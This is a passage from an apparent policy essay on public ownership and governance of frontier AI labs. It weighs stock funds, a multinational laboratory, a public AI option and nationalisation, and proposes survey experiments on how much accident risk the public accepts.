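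Even partial ownership could make the state a weaker overseer. Sanders and Schneier argue that a state that owns AI stock gains when the companies grow, which gives it a reason to relax rules and suppress competitors. Norway's wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies, and in their view this has held back the country's climate policy more than it has made the companies greener. A safety rule that cut the AI companies' value by 10% would cost the senator's $7 trillion fund $700 billion. Each person's yearly dividend would fall by about $100, giving voters their own reason to oppose the rule. The commission would have the right to block dangerous decisions, but it is hard to say whether that would outweigh these incentives.

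The other proposals would weaken outside checks in different ways. In a multinational laboratory, governments with competing interests would watch each other, which is probably the best protection against a state excusing its own mistakes. But they might also block one another's attempts to fix a problem. With an AI Public Option, customers could switch to a private model, but the government would regulate its own competitors and could write rules that favour its product.

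### The nearest finding and the missing test for each proposal

The finding most relevant to a crash programme is Americans' confidence in the military as a developer in 2018. A useful experiment would describe the same AGI project to people but vary who runs it (the Pentagon, a civilian agency or a company), its yearly accident risk (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000) and whether outsiders can see the safety results. Comparing responses to the Pentagon and the civilian agency would show how much the military label matters.

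For the multinational laboratory, the relevant evidence is the RAND survey by Sargent and colleagues, in which partnerships were more popular than the US government or private firms alone. But Fathom's results suggest that this support depends on how much control the United States would keep. Researchers should therefore tell respondents who belongs to the laboratory and how its members vote, and test versions with and without China. They should also survey several countries, because an American and a German may accept quite different risks from a laboratory that neither of their governments controls.

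An AI Public Option would probably start with weaker models, so the British visa experiment is the most relevant evidence. If its result also held for AI assistants, a public model could be slightly less accurate and still attract as many people, but not if it were as far behind as Apertus. Lee and Yang's planned experiment on AI assistants would test this for everyday use, but it would have to include a risk of serious harm to provide evidence about safety.

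Nationalisation would turn a company that uses AI into a government agency that uses AI. Collins and Jones found that Americans trusted the leaders of such companies and agencies about equally, so there is little reason to expect nationalisation to change public tolerance much. A better test would describe one laboratory to all respondents and tell a random half that it has become a public agency with the same staff, model and accident risk. Respondents would then be less likely to imagine different technology than when they compare an unnamed agency with an unnamed firm. Half of each group should also read that an independent body inspects the laboratory, so that researchers can separate the effect of changing the operator from the effect of losing an outside check.

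The stock fund changes who owns the system, which is also what the Australian breast screening experiment varied while keeping a public programme as the operator. Respondents' average preference for a publicly owned algorithm is therefore better evidence of the risk people accept from such a system than Verasight's 69% is. An experiment is still needed that keeps a company in charge of a frontier model, varies whether the public owns none, half or all of the stock, and states the yearly chance of a serious accident. Only some respondents would read about a dividend, because those who expect $1,000 a year may accept more risk for the money alone.
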